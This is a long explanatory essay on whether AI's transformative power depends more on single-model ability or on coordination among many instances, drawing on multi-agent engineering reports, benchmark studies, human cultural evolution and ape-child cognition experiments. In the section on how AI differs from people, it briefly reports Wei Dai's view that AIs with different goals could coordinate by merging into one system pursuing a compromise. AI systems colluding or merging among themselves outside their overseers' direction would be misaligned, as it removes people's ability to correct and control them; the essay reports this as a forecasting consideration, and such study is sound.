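# Coordination or individual intelligence: which makes AI systems transformative?

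## What is being compared: one model's ability and many instances working together

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce prose, code and other output. One model can work on a problem alone, or a company can run thousands of copies that divide the problem up. Forecasters trying to predict when such systems will become transformative, meaning able to change the economy, science or the balance of power on a large scale, have mostly tracked the ability of single models. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to measure. Many scholars of human evolution credit our species' success more to shared knowledge and division of labour than to individual brainpower, and these researchers infer that the power of AI will likewise depend on how well many copies work together.

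### Instances and context windows

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have a trillion or more. After training, the weights are an ordinary file, and running the model means loading that file onto chips and giving the model text. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal.

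Extra copies of a model cost little to run because they can share the same hardware. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights out of memory, but one reading can serve many sessions at once. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works through an example using an open model with a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes. On a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions run side by side, if each starts from 8,000 tokens of text. With 25,000 tokens each, the number drops to 130. Epoch AI estimates that 27,000 racks of this type had been sold by the end of 2025, so even 130 sessions on each would make about three and a half million. These figures are theoretical, and real systems run less efficiently, but they are in line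 with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects of future models. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computing used to train one can afterwards run millions of instances, which may work on unrelated tasks or collaborate.

All these instances have the same weights, and so the same skills and background knowledge, but each works from different text. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The largest windows of Anthropic's Claude models hold a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which may drop details.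 Accuracy and recall also decline as the text grows longer, which engineers call context rot, and this can cause problems well before the window is nearly full.

Instances can share what they find out only as text. One instance can write notes for a later one to read. A user can also fork a session, as Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes, so that a new copy starts with the whole conversation so far, though the two context windows diverge after that.

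### Three ways to spend more computing on a task

Suppose a user is willing to pay for five times the computing of a single attempt. The simplest option is to let one agent think longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) sets up its single agent this way, giving one model call the entire budget of "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer. This keeps everything the agent has worked out in one context window, but the steps run one after another and the window fills up.

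The user could instead run five copies that never communicate, which is known as independent sampling. Each copy attempts the whole task, and a vote or a judge then selects an answer. This takes little longer than one attempt. Its weakness is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrow a formula from survey statistics to express this:

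N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents, ρ is how strongly their answers agree (0 for independent answers, 1 for complete agreement), and N_eff is the number of independent agents that would provide as much evidence. With thirty agents and ρ at 0.5, N_eff is just under 2. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a ρ of about 0.97 among copies of a small model before any copy had seen another's answer. The formula describes agents that answer the same question and has little bearing on agents that each take a different part of a job.

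Agents that take on different parts of a task usually need to exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the decisions about who does what. In a centralised team one agent makes those decisions, while in a decentralised team the members make them through discussion. Either kind of team faces what the paper calls a coordination tax, because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages, and writing and reading them uses computing that could have gone into the task.

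### A literature search with five agents

Suppose someone asks whether insecticide-treated bed nets still prevent malaria where mosquitoes have grown resistant. A lead agent and four searcher agents look for the answer. The procedure below follows the design in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account of a Claude feature.

The lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because a long search could overflow the window and cut the plan off. It then writes a brief for each searcher, with an aim, a format for the results, advice on sources and the limits of the assignment. One searcher covers laboratory tests, another field trials in Africa, a third trials elsewhere, and the last existing reviews. Each starts with little more than its brief, runs its own searches and returns a short summary of what it read. The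 lead agent compares the four summaries, orders further searches if it finds a gap, and writes the answer.

A shared store helps the searchers avoid duplicating each other's work. It is a file or set of files that all the agents can read and write. For the bed nets, it might list every paper already read, with a line on each, so that two searchers do not summarise the same trial. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes a working version. A task list marks each item as pending, in progress or completed. When an agent finishes an item, it claims the next free one, and a lock on the file prevents two agents from claiming the same item. Messages go through a separate mailbox.

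Anthropic reports that running several searchers at once, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Delays between agents reduce some of that saving. In the system as Anthropic described it, the lead agent waits for the slowest searcher and cannot redirect the others in the meantime. In the programming tool, according to Anthropic, agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which holds up every task that depends on it. Vague instructions also waste effort. Given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one of Anthropic's searchers researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains. An early version of the system also started fifty agents for a simple query.

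Lost information is harder to notice than lost time. Say the searcher on African trials reads that the nets in one trial were three years old, and leaves this out of its digest as a minor detail. The searcher on laboratory tests learns that the insecticide wears off after two years, and reports it. Together the two facts would explain why that trial went badly. A single agent that had read both papers would have both facts in its context window, but here no agent does.

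Tran and Kiela turn this into a theorem. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team would produce from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Whoever holds C could generate the messages from it and then apply whatever rule the team applies to them, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

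The theorem assumes that an agent has all of C and uses it perfectly, and both assumptions can fail. Context rot keeps an agent from using C perfectly, and the inequality doesn't establish whether a poorly used context is better than a team's messages. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up as contexts get longer or noisier. C may also be too large for a single agent's context window. If each of the four searchers reads 400,000 tokens of papers, the total is 1.6 million tokens, which is more than a million-token window can hold.

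### Individual capability, coordination capacity, collective capability

Individual capability is what one agent can do alone with a given amount of computing. Coordination capacity is how much a group gains from dividing work, sharing findings and combining results, beyond what its members achieve separately. Collective capability is what the whole group achieves, which depends on individual capability, the number of agents and coordination capacity.

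Suppose there are a hundred relevant papers on bed nets. One agent finds 40 of them with one unit of computing and 60 with five units. Five copies working without contact, with one unit each, find 55 between them after a program merges their lists, since they mostly find the same papers. A team of five, also with one unit each, finds 80. The team's collective capability is then 80 papers, and its coordination capacity is 25, the difference between 80 and 55. Under matched compute, where the single agent may use as much computing in total as the team, the team is ahead by 20. Comparing the team with one agent on one unit would show a doubling, from 40 to 80, but half of that increase would come from the extra computing alone.

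Coordination capacity can also be negative. Psychologists call it process loss when a group does worse than its members' abilities would allow. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), simulated teams of people and AI did no better than a single agent at producing well-supported hypotheses. The three-person team exchanged more messages than the smaller teams and had the weakest results.

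The answer also depends on which member the group has to beat. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) takes two standards from organisational psychology. A team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best. On a series of benchmarks, the paper's discussion groups of four AI models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. In a team of identical copies, the average and best members perform about equally well, so the choice of standard matters mainly for mixed teams.

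A team's success therefore does not show what caused it. Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as searchers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Good division of labour may be the reason. But Anthropic's teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for a single agent, and on another test, of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The choice of model also mattered, as moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget. Tokens and teamwork partly overlap as explanations. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that one agent could not have made good use of so many tokens within one context, so spreading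 them over several windows is part of what the team contributes.

Controls can separate some of these causes. In debates between AI agents, each agent sees the others' answers and may revise its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna added groups in which the agent saw only its own earlier answer, and groups in which it saw text of similar length about other questions. Rereading its own answer raised an agent's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Compared with that, seeing real peers' answers changed accuracy by at most 3 points. Without such controls, a debate can easily get credit for gains that a second look would have produced. Most of these models were small and all answered set questions, so the result may not carry over to large models that divide up a long project.

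Coordination capacity depends partly on individual capability. The lead agent needs skill to write a clear brief and to spot the gap between two digests. In 2025, engineers at Anthropic still wrote rules into the prompt for how many searchers to start. Epoch AI expects such rules to give way to models that learn in training when to start other instances and how to direct them. To the extent that this happens, a new model will change coordination capacity and individual capability at once, making them harder to tell apart.

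### Benchmark scores and the question they leave open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or an automatic check, and a single-model score is usually the share of those tasks that one model completes alone. Forecasters rely on these scores because testers can give each new model the same tasks under nearly the same conditions, which yields a series to extrapolate from. A team's result depends much more on how the team is set up, and it costs more to obtain. Single-model scores are still some guide to how teams perform. Kim and colleagues rated nine models on a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, and average performance rose with the rating for both single agents and the four kinds of team they tried.

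Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows one way forecasters go from one agent to many. It estimates about 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, by dividing the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models were producing each day by the tokens needed for one person's working day. One of the two estimates of tokens per working day comes from tests by METR, an organisation that compares AI agents with people on software tasks of known length. The calculation is based on the number of copies and what each can do alone, so it leaves out what they gain or lose by working together.

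Forecasters who could track only one quantity, either the ability of one model or the gain from joining many, could choose by comparing how the two change over time. Comparing their shares of collective capability won't settle the choice, just as neither the length nor the width of a field can be said to contribute more of its area. If the gain from joining copies rises in step with the ability of single models, single-model scores are an adequate guide to AI's effects, even if coordination accounts for much of what AI systems achieve. If the gain moves separately, forecasts based on those scores will get the timing and size of AI's effects wrong. This could happen because someone finds a better way to organise agents while scores stand still, or because teams stop improving while scores climb.

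## The argument from human evolution to AI, and the replies to it

The idea that coordination will determine how powerful AI becomes is based largely on research into how humans spread across the planet, much of which concerns Arctic clothing and seal hunting. Its relevance to AI depends on what set humans apart from other apes and on how closely a thousand copies of a model resemble a human population.

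### Why nobody survives the Arctic alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably smarter than other animals, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. Their example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic. Surviving a winter there, at −25 to −35 °C, requires a parka made from caribou skins, which have fur of the right thickness only in autumn. It also requires a snow house with a low entrance tunnel that keeps the heat in, and a stone lamp that burns seal fat, since there are no trees. Hunters have to know that seals keep breathing holes open in the ice, and that only snow-covered ice muffles a hunter's footsteps. Researchers use the term cumulative culture for this kind of knowledge, which improves over generations until no individual could invent it alone.

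What Boyd and colleagues call "the lost European explorer experiment" has happened several times. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's two ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The island was so rich in game that the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had food for three years, an extensive library and two years to learn to live off the land, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived both winters. Amundsen's party was also much smaller than Franklin's and needed less food from the land, which probably explains part of the difference.

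A second example avoids that problem. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. For about forty years the survivors remembered these tools but couldn't work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and brought the tools back, and the population grew again.

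The people in both examples had the same kind of brain. Franklin's sailors and the Netsilik differed in what they had learned, so the comparison is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough without culture. But it doesn't show how far culture would get without human intelligence. Testing that would require trying to teach what the Netsilik knew to animals without human intelligence, such as chimpanzees.

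Boyd and colleagues also ask how copying others could help a population at all, and the answer is less obvious than it looks. Copying is cheaper than finding things out. But suppose a useful behaviour is worth *b*, and working it out costs *c*, so that someone who learns alone ends up with *b* − *c*. An imitator pays nothing but risks copying something out of date, because whoever first worked it out may have done so under different conditions. Let *q* be the chance that the copied behaviour still works. As imitators become more common, they increasingly copy other imitators, and *q* falls until

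*bq* = *b* − *c*

Imitators and learners then do equally well, and both get *b* − *c*, which is what everyone would get without imitation. In this simplified version of the model, the imitators are free riders who multiply until imitating no longer has an advantage over learning.

Culture therefore has to do more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways people can benefit from it. They can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard. They can start from a bow that already works, since adjusting one is much easier than designing one from scratch. They can also copy whoever does best without knowing why that person succeeds. A hunter might copy the shape of a bow from the best bowyer in the village and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next one. The resulting bow could be better than any from the previous generation without anyone having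 invented anything.

### The inference to AI, premise by premise

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, extend this history to AI. They hold that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thought without changing individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved part of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, and they consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

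They expect AI to continue the sequence. An agent with a hard problem would start copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results, and any copy could do the same. They therefore argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Giansiracusa (2026), in the *Time* article *AI Colonies Are Coming*, likewise sees the frontier of AI as what a colony of models can accomplish together.

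The sequence is uneven as evidence. Primatologists dispute the link between group size and intelligence, and calling a system of grain accounts intelligent stretches the word a long way. The inference to AI also has several steps, which can fail separately:

1. Humans became powerful mainly through accumulated knowledge and division of labour, and much less through what one brain can work out.
2. Later leaps, such as those that followed writing, came from better ways of sharing and organising, while individual brains stayed much the same.
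3. AI instances resemble people in the ways that made sharing so valuable. Each can learn and do only a small part of what a large task requires, and the others can use what it finds.
4. Better organisation of instances can add a great deal that better single models would not have added anyway.
5. So AI's transformative power will depend mainly on coordination capacity, and forecasts based on single-model scores track the wrong quantity.

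The premise about writing and later institutions is the easiest to accept, since brains can't have changed much in five thousand years. The claim about what first made humans powerful is harder to establish, because brains and culture were changing together. Even if both are true, the conclusion also requires the two premises about AI. Controlled tests could refute the fourth premise, for example by finding that a team's advantage over a single agent with the same amount of computing disappears as models improve.

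### The case for individual ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the gap between apes and people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he notes that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. He thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information. Organ size can change quickly under selection, so if an early ape-like ancestor had needed only a larger brain to become human, humans would probably have evolved sooner.

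He also argues that extra intelligence kept paying off. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for their needs, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work for less. Theirs grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worth having. He ranks the ways of investing in minds as

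quantity < (size, speed) < quality

so that adding more minds pays least and designing better ones pays most. His plainest example is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. The ranking is informal, as he says himself, and he offers no numbers for it.

Yudkowsky was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted very fast growth in an economy of software copies of human brains. He objected that Hanson's model increased the number of workers but left out the possibility of better ones. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean you think it's negligible.

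A 1999 chess match gives some idea of what large groups can and can't do. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team. According to Yudkowsky, it played far above the level of its strongest members, so its coordination capacity was well above zero. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because Kasparov was reading the team's public forum, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, and because most of the voters were too weak at chess to add much.

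The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different case for individual thought in *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010). He takes the term "cognitive niche" from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who used it for a way of life based on reasoning about causes and on cooperation. Plants and animals evolve defences against being eaten, such as poison, armour or speed, but these improve only over many generations. People can devise a trap or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, so they win the arms race. Pinker gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked out an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the noise. On their next attempt they dug in the right place.

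Boyd and colleagues reply that this view overrates what people work out for themselves. If tools come from reasoning, their users should usually understand why they work, which isn't necessary if tools come from many generations of copying and small changes. Fijian food taboos fit the copying account. They reduce poisoning by keeping pregnant and nursing women from eating fish that often carry toxins, but the women who share these taboos explain them in quite different ways. The armadillo hunt fits both accounts, since Pinker himself describes the hunters as having inherited some of their methods and improvised others. This kind of improvisation adds to existing knowledge, and neither side denies that both improvisation and inherited knowledge are needed.

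### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known dispute about apes and AI concerns speed. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that AI will transform the world gradually, because developers will build slightly worse versions of any powerful system first. Human evolution looks like a counterexample. As Yudkowsky puts it, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" and not even 10% of our impact on the environment.

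Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that evolution wasn't selecting for that impact. Chimpanzees don't live by making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities. Small changes to an ape might have improved them greatly, but natural selection doesn't favor a change for its future benefits. Passing on knowledge also helps the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from it. When these abilities began to matter for survival, they improved fast. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, so Christiano expects no comparable jump.

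In a published online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from humans but no account of how much ability a given improvement adds. His main point was that a small change had been enough to make humans capable in many fields. Evolution can add only a few genes at a time, and it selected human brains for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet those brains later proved able to build nuclear plants. He concluded that there must be designs that improve performance in a great many fields at once, whether or not anyone is looking for them, and that AI developers may come across one.

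On either account, a small biological change could have had enormous effects. The example favours watching single models if the change made individuals better at reasoning in general, but groups if it made them better at learning from each other. Christiano lists accumulating culture among the abilities that evolution neglected, so AI developers may be neglecting something similar. They could train and test models one at a time for years, then discover that a simple change makes copies work together far better.

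*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, takes this risk seriously, giving only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple yet powerful improvement to AI. It suggests that someone who had studied chimpanzees but never seen a cultural species would not have guessed how much chimpanzees stood to gain from culture. It lists getting several AIs to interact in the right way among the things that may be hard to train for. That worry was reasonable when teams of agents were rare, but it is less reasonable now that Anthropic sells one and Epoch AI expects developers to train models for teamwork.

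The critique also asks why other animals have so little culture. It puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't favour cultural skills directly, and 15% on those skills being too complex for such animals to acquire. The remaining 40% goes to the possibility that culture is of little use to a species that isn't already clever and sociable. One reason is that culture depends on accurate copying. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average

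1 / (1 − *p*)

steps before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 steps to 20. A modest gain in individual ability could therefore bring a large gain in what a group accumulates. If AI teams work in the same way, single-model scores could rise steadily while team performance jumps. The scores would still measure the cause of the jump, but anyone extending the trend in a straight line would miss it.

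### Brains and culture together

Many researchers now think that brains and culture drove each other's growth. The brains of our ancestors more than tripled in size over the last few million years, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how culture could have caused this. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) simulates a feedback loop. When animals copy each other accurately, useful traditions accumulate. Individuals then gain more from being good at learning them, so selection favours still better learners. In the simulations, the loop was more likely to start when some traditions helped the individual and others helped the group. Such a model can show that the process is possible, but not that it happened.

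*The origins of human cumulative culture* gives culture the leading role. In its account, our ancestors came to depend on each other for food, which made it more important to pass on knowledge well, and advanced human cognition evolved as a result. Pinker starts from reasoning but also describes a feedback loop, in which know-how, language and cooperation each raise the value of the other two. He thinks it is no coincidence that all three are so highly developed in the same species.

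Group life doesn't always make individuals cleverer, however, because a good group can partly replace individual ability. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) points out that living with others creates uncertainty that an animal has to deal with, but can also remove uncertainty and so reduce the need for cognition.

If the mixed view is right, it makes little sense to say that humans owe their power "mainly" to culture, because each factor multiplied the effect of the other. Some writers on AI go much further than the anthropologists in crediting culture. The forum post *Limits to Learning* applies the cultural account to AI and calls the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people "small to none". But the same post describes human brains as genetically adapted to absorb culture quickly, which is a difference between individuals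 with very large effects. The equivalent feedback loop in AI would be developers training each new model on the work of teams of older ones. Single-model scores would then rise partly because of earlier coordination.

### How AI systems differ from people

Developers train AI models on an enormous amount of human writing, and Evans and colleagues describe the result as the accumulated culture of humanity made computationally active. They take this as a sign that intelligence is social, but it also weakens their case for teams. Much of what humans gained over other apes came from having any access to accumulated knowledge, and a single instance of a model has that access before it communicates with another. One model working alone may therefore already have the largest gain from culture.

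Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection by comparing a hundred million minds that pass on 1% of what they learn with a thousand that pass on everything. The thousand could still lose if most of the benefit comes from being able to pass on anything at all. But he suggests that people may be far closer to the beginning of what communication can achieve than to the end, because they still have to put what they know into speech and writing. The printing press came long after writing and still brought large gains.

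Producing new knowledge is different from using stored knowledge. *Limits to Learning* argues that intelligence depends on data and that most data has to come from trial and error in the world, which groups can do faster than individuals. It treats the board game Go as a special case, because a program can generate as much data as it needs by playing itself. AI systems are closer to this case where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. Where progress depends on field trials or clinical studies, many agents may help plan the work and interpret the results, but they will still have to wait for the experiments.

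Developers can also make each AI system more capable. A human society that wanted more thinking power had to add people, teach them or organise them better, because it couldn't give anyone a bigger brain. An AI company can train a larger or better model and run it for longer. History since the invention of writing therefore shows what organisation can do when individual ability stays fixed, which is not the case for AI. This is probably the most serious problem for the inference from human institutions to AI, because fixed individual ability is what made organisation so important.

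The ease of copying AI models supports the case for coordination. Every human expert needs years of schooling, most of which repeats work that others have already done. Kasparov's opponents couldn't transfer their best player's skill to the rest, but a company can copy a capable model onto as many chips as it can afford. It also decides how many agents look for new information and how many reuse it, so free riders won't spread as they do among imitators in Boyd and colleagues' model. Copied files are also exact, unlike the summaries that agents write for each other.

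Copies could also pool what they learn. Large-scale training already works somewhat like this. Many copies of a model start with the same weights, and each processes different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each benefits from examples it never processed. In principle, developers could do the same with the experience instances gain at work, so that a lesson learned in one hospital or law firm would reach every instance. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have stressed this advantage over people, who pass on what they know slowly.

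Pooling would make large numbers of copies more valuable, as the coordination-first view predicts. But it would produce a new set of weights that could be tested in a single instance, so forecasters who relied on single-model scores would still see the improvement, at least once the update was complete. They would miss it only if they assumed that future scores depend on computing and research but not on the number of copies at work.

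Conflicts of interest may also be smaller among copies. A person who shares knowledge may get nothing back, and the listener may be deceived. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* mentions both problems as possible reasons why language is so rare in nature. Copies with the same goals would have less reason to deceive each other. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI, argues that AIs could coordinate easily even when their goals differ, for example by replacing themselves with one system that pursues a compromise between those goals.

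If he is right, AI groups could grow much larger than human organisations before internal conflict wore them down. Coordination would then be less of a bottleneck, and individual capability might set the limit instead. But copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goals. Two copies with separate assignments have conflicting goals whenever they need the same chips or the same file. Evans and colleagues expect agents to need courts, markets and other institutions with defined roles, which suggests that copies would sometimes come into conflict.

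Similarity also has a drawback, because copies that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. If their answers agree as closely as those of the small model that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, even a million copies voting would provide hardly more evidence than one. Larger models, or copies given different sources, may agree less. Dividing up the job doesn't remove the problem, since a false belief in the shared weights can still cause errors in every part.

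The same similarity could slow anything like cultural evolution among AIs. Copying the most successful bowyer improves a village's bows only if some bowyers make better ones than others, and recombining designs requires designs that differ. The argument by Evans and colleagues also depends on agents having distinct perspectives. Developers can create some variety by giving copies different instructions and sources, or by mixing models from different companies, though Pappu and colleagues found that mixed teams have trouble making use of their best member. Pooling and merging reduce this variety. The more completely copies share what they have learned, the less each can add to or correct in the others' work.

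## Apes, children and primate brains

If people owe their power mainly to what they learn from each other, a small child should already be far better than an ape at learning from others, but not much better at anything else. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this because it holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from others, which then build up people's other abilities. The rival general intelligence hypothesis holds that a larger brain makes people better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. Psychologists have tested the two hypotheses by giving children and apes the same problems. Biologists have compared many species to study a related question, what made primate brains grow.

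### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years away from formal schooling. Each participant worked alone with a human experimenter for a total of three to five hours over several days.

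Ten tasks dealt with the physical world. The child or ape had to track a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, pick the larger of two amounts, work out from a noise where a reward was, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six dealt with other people. They included copying the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, following someone's gaze, and working out what someone was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each type of skill.

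| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Cause and effect | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

On the physical tasks overall, children and chimpanzees both got 68% right and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, children scored 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues therefore take the result as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

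The children's lead varied widely between tasks. Much of the social gap comes from learning by watching, which was tested with one task of only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over chimpanzees on social skills falls from 38 points to about 20. The hypothesis specifically predicts a large gap in learning from others, but three trials per child are limited evidence for it. The children had no lead on another social task, gesturing towards a cup to get the reward inside.

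Children and chimpanzees tied overall on cause and effect, but children did better on three of the four tasks, averaging 80% on those three against the chimpanzees' 63%. Chimpanzees drew level because they were far better at the fourth task, pulling in a reward with a stick (74% to 23%), which had a single trial. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore differ in a broader ability to understand causes that can't be seen, including other people's intentions. They find it plausible that this ability evolved for dealing with people and later spread to objects. If it was general from the start, the result fits the cultural account and Pinker's, which begins with reasoning about causes, equally well.

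### Human testers, captive apes and talking children

A human ran every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no evidence that apes do better with a partner of their own species. The apes weren't intimidated either. They approached new people and objects more readily than the children did, and bolder apes scored no higher on the social tasks. But an ape can be at ease and still take little interest in what a human is doing. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, and suggest that this pattern evolved because dogs lived among people. The social tasks may therefore partly measure how well an animal reads humans.

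These apes had the richest surroundings available to captive apes and grew up in close contact with the people who fed them, so they had more practice with humans than any wild ape. This weakens the objection that captivity lowered their scores. But a young ape has fewer skills to learn from its elders in a sanctuary than in a forest, so the scores may still understate what wild apes can learn.

The children's upbringing is harder to account for. Testing them before school ruled out the effects of writing and arithmetic, but not of a year of conversation, so the results can't separate skills children are born with from those they acquire by living among people who talk to them. The age gap is another problem, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children two and a half. Human adults are far better than apes at physical problems too, and the cultural intelligence hypothesis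 attributes this to years of learning from others. But children's brains also mature during those years, so a comparison at one age can't show how much of the later improvement comes from culture and how much from the brain.

Results from monkeys raise doubts about the tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had scores largely comparable to those of apes on the same tasks. A later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, makes a similar claim about a bird. A chimpanzee's brain is several times the size of a macaque's, and if the tests can't detect any benefit from the difference, they may be too coarse to measure general intelligence. In that case, the similar scores of toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks are weaker evidence that their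 general intelligence is similar. Children's lead on the social tasks is harder to attribute to coarse tests, because the same tests did separate children from both kinds of ape.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Herrmann and colleagues measured what individuals can learn from a demonstrator. Cumulative culture also requires members of a group to build on each other's discoveries. Dean, Kendal and colleagues designed a puzzle box to test this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Pushing a door sideways released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children got larger, more attractive stickers at each stage. Two individuals could work at the box at once while others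 watched.

Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each. Of the 33 animals, one reached the third stage and four more reached the second. In four other groups the researchers first trained a female to solve all three stages, and her example made little difference. The capuchins had 53 hours, and only two got as far as the second stage. Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds had two and a half hours each, and 15 of the 35 children reached the third stage.

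The children treated the box as a shared task. The researchers counted 23 cases of one child instructing another, with remarks such as "push that button there", and 215 cases of a child giving away a sticker. The apes and monkeys never voluntarily gave food away. Children who received more instruction and gifts, and who copied more, tended to get further. None of the 11 children who received no instruction or gifts and did not copy others reached the third stage.

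Dean and colleagues also checked four other explanations for the animals' failure: thieves discouraged the animals that solved the box, dominant animals kept the others away, the group ignored low-ranking inventors, or animals stopped exploring once they had a solution that worked. The data supported none of these. Chimpanzees that lost more food to thieves got further, probably because there was more to steal from them.

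A correlation between help and success doesn't show that the help was necessary. Dean and colleagues argue that a child's own cleverness can't explain why others teach it or give it stickers. But *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) points out that a child who shows no interest in the box may attract less help and also learn less. Reindl and colleagues gave the same box to 35 children of the same age, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine solved all three stages without help.

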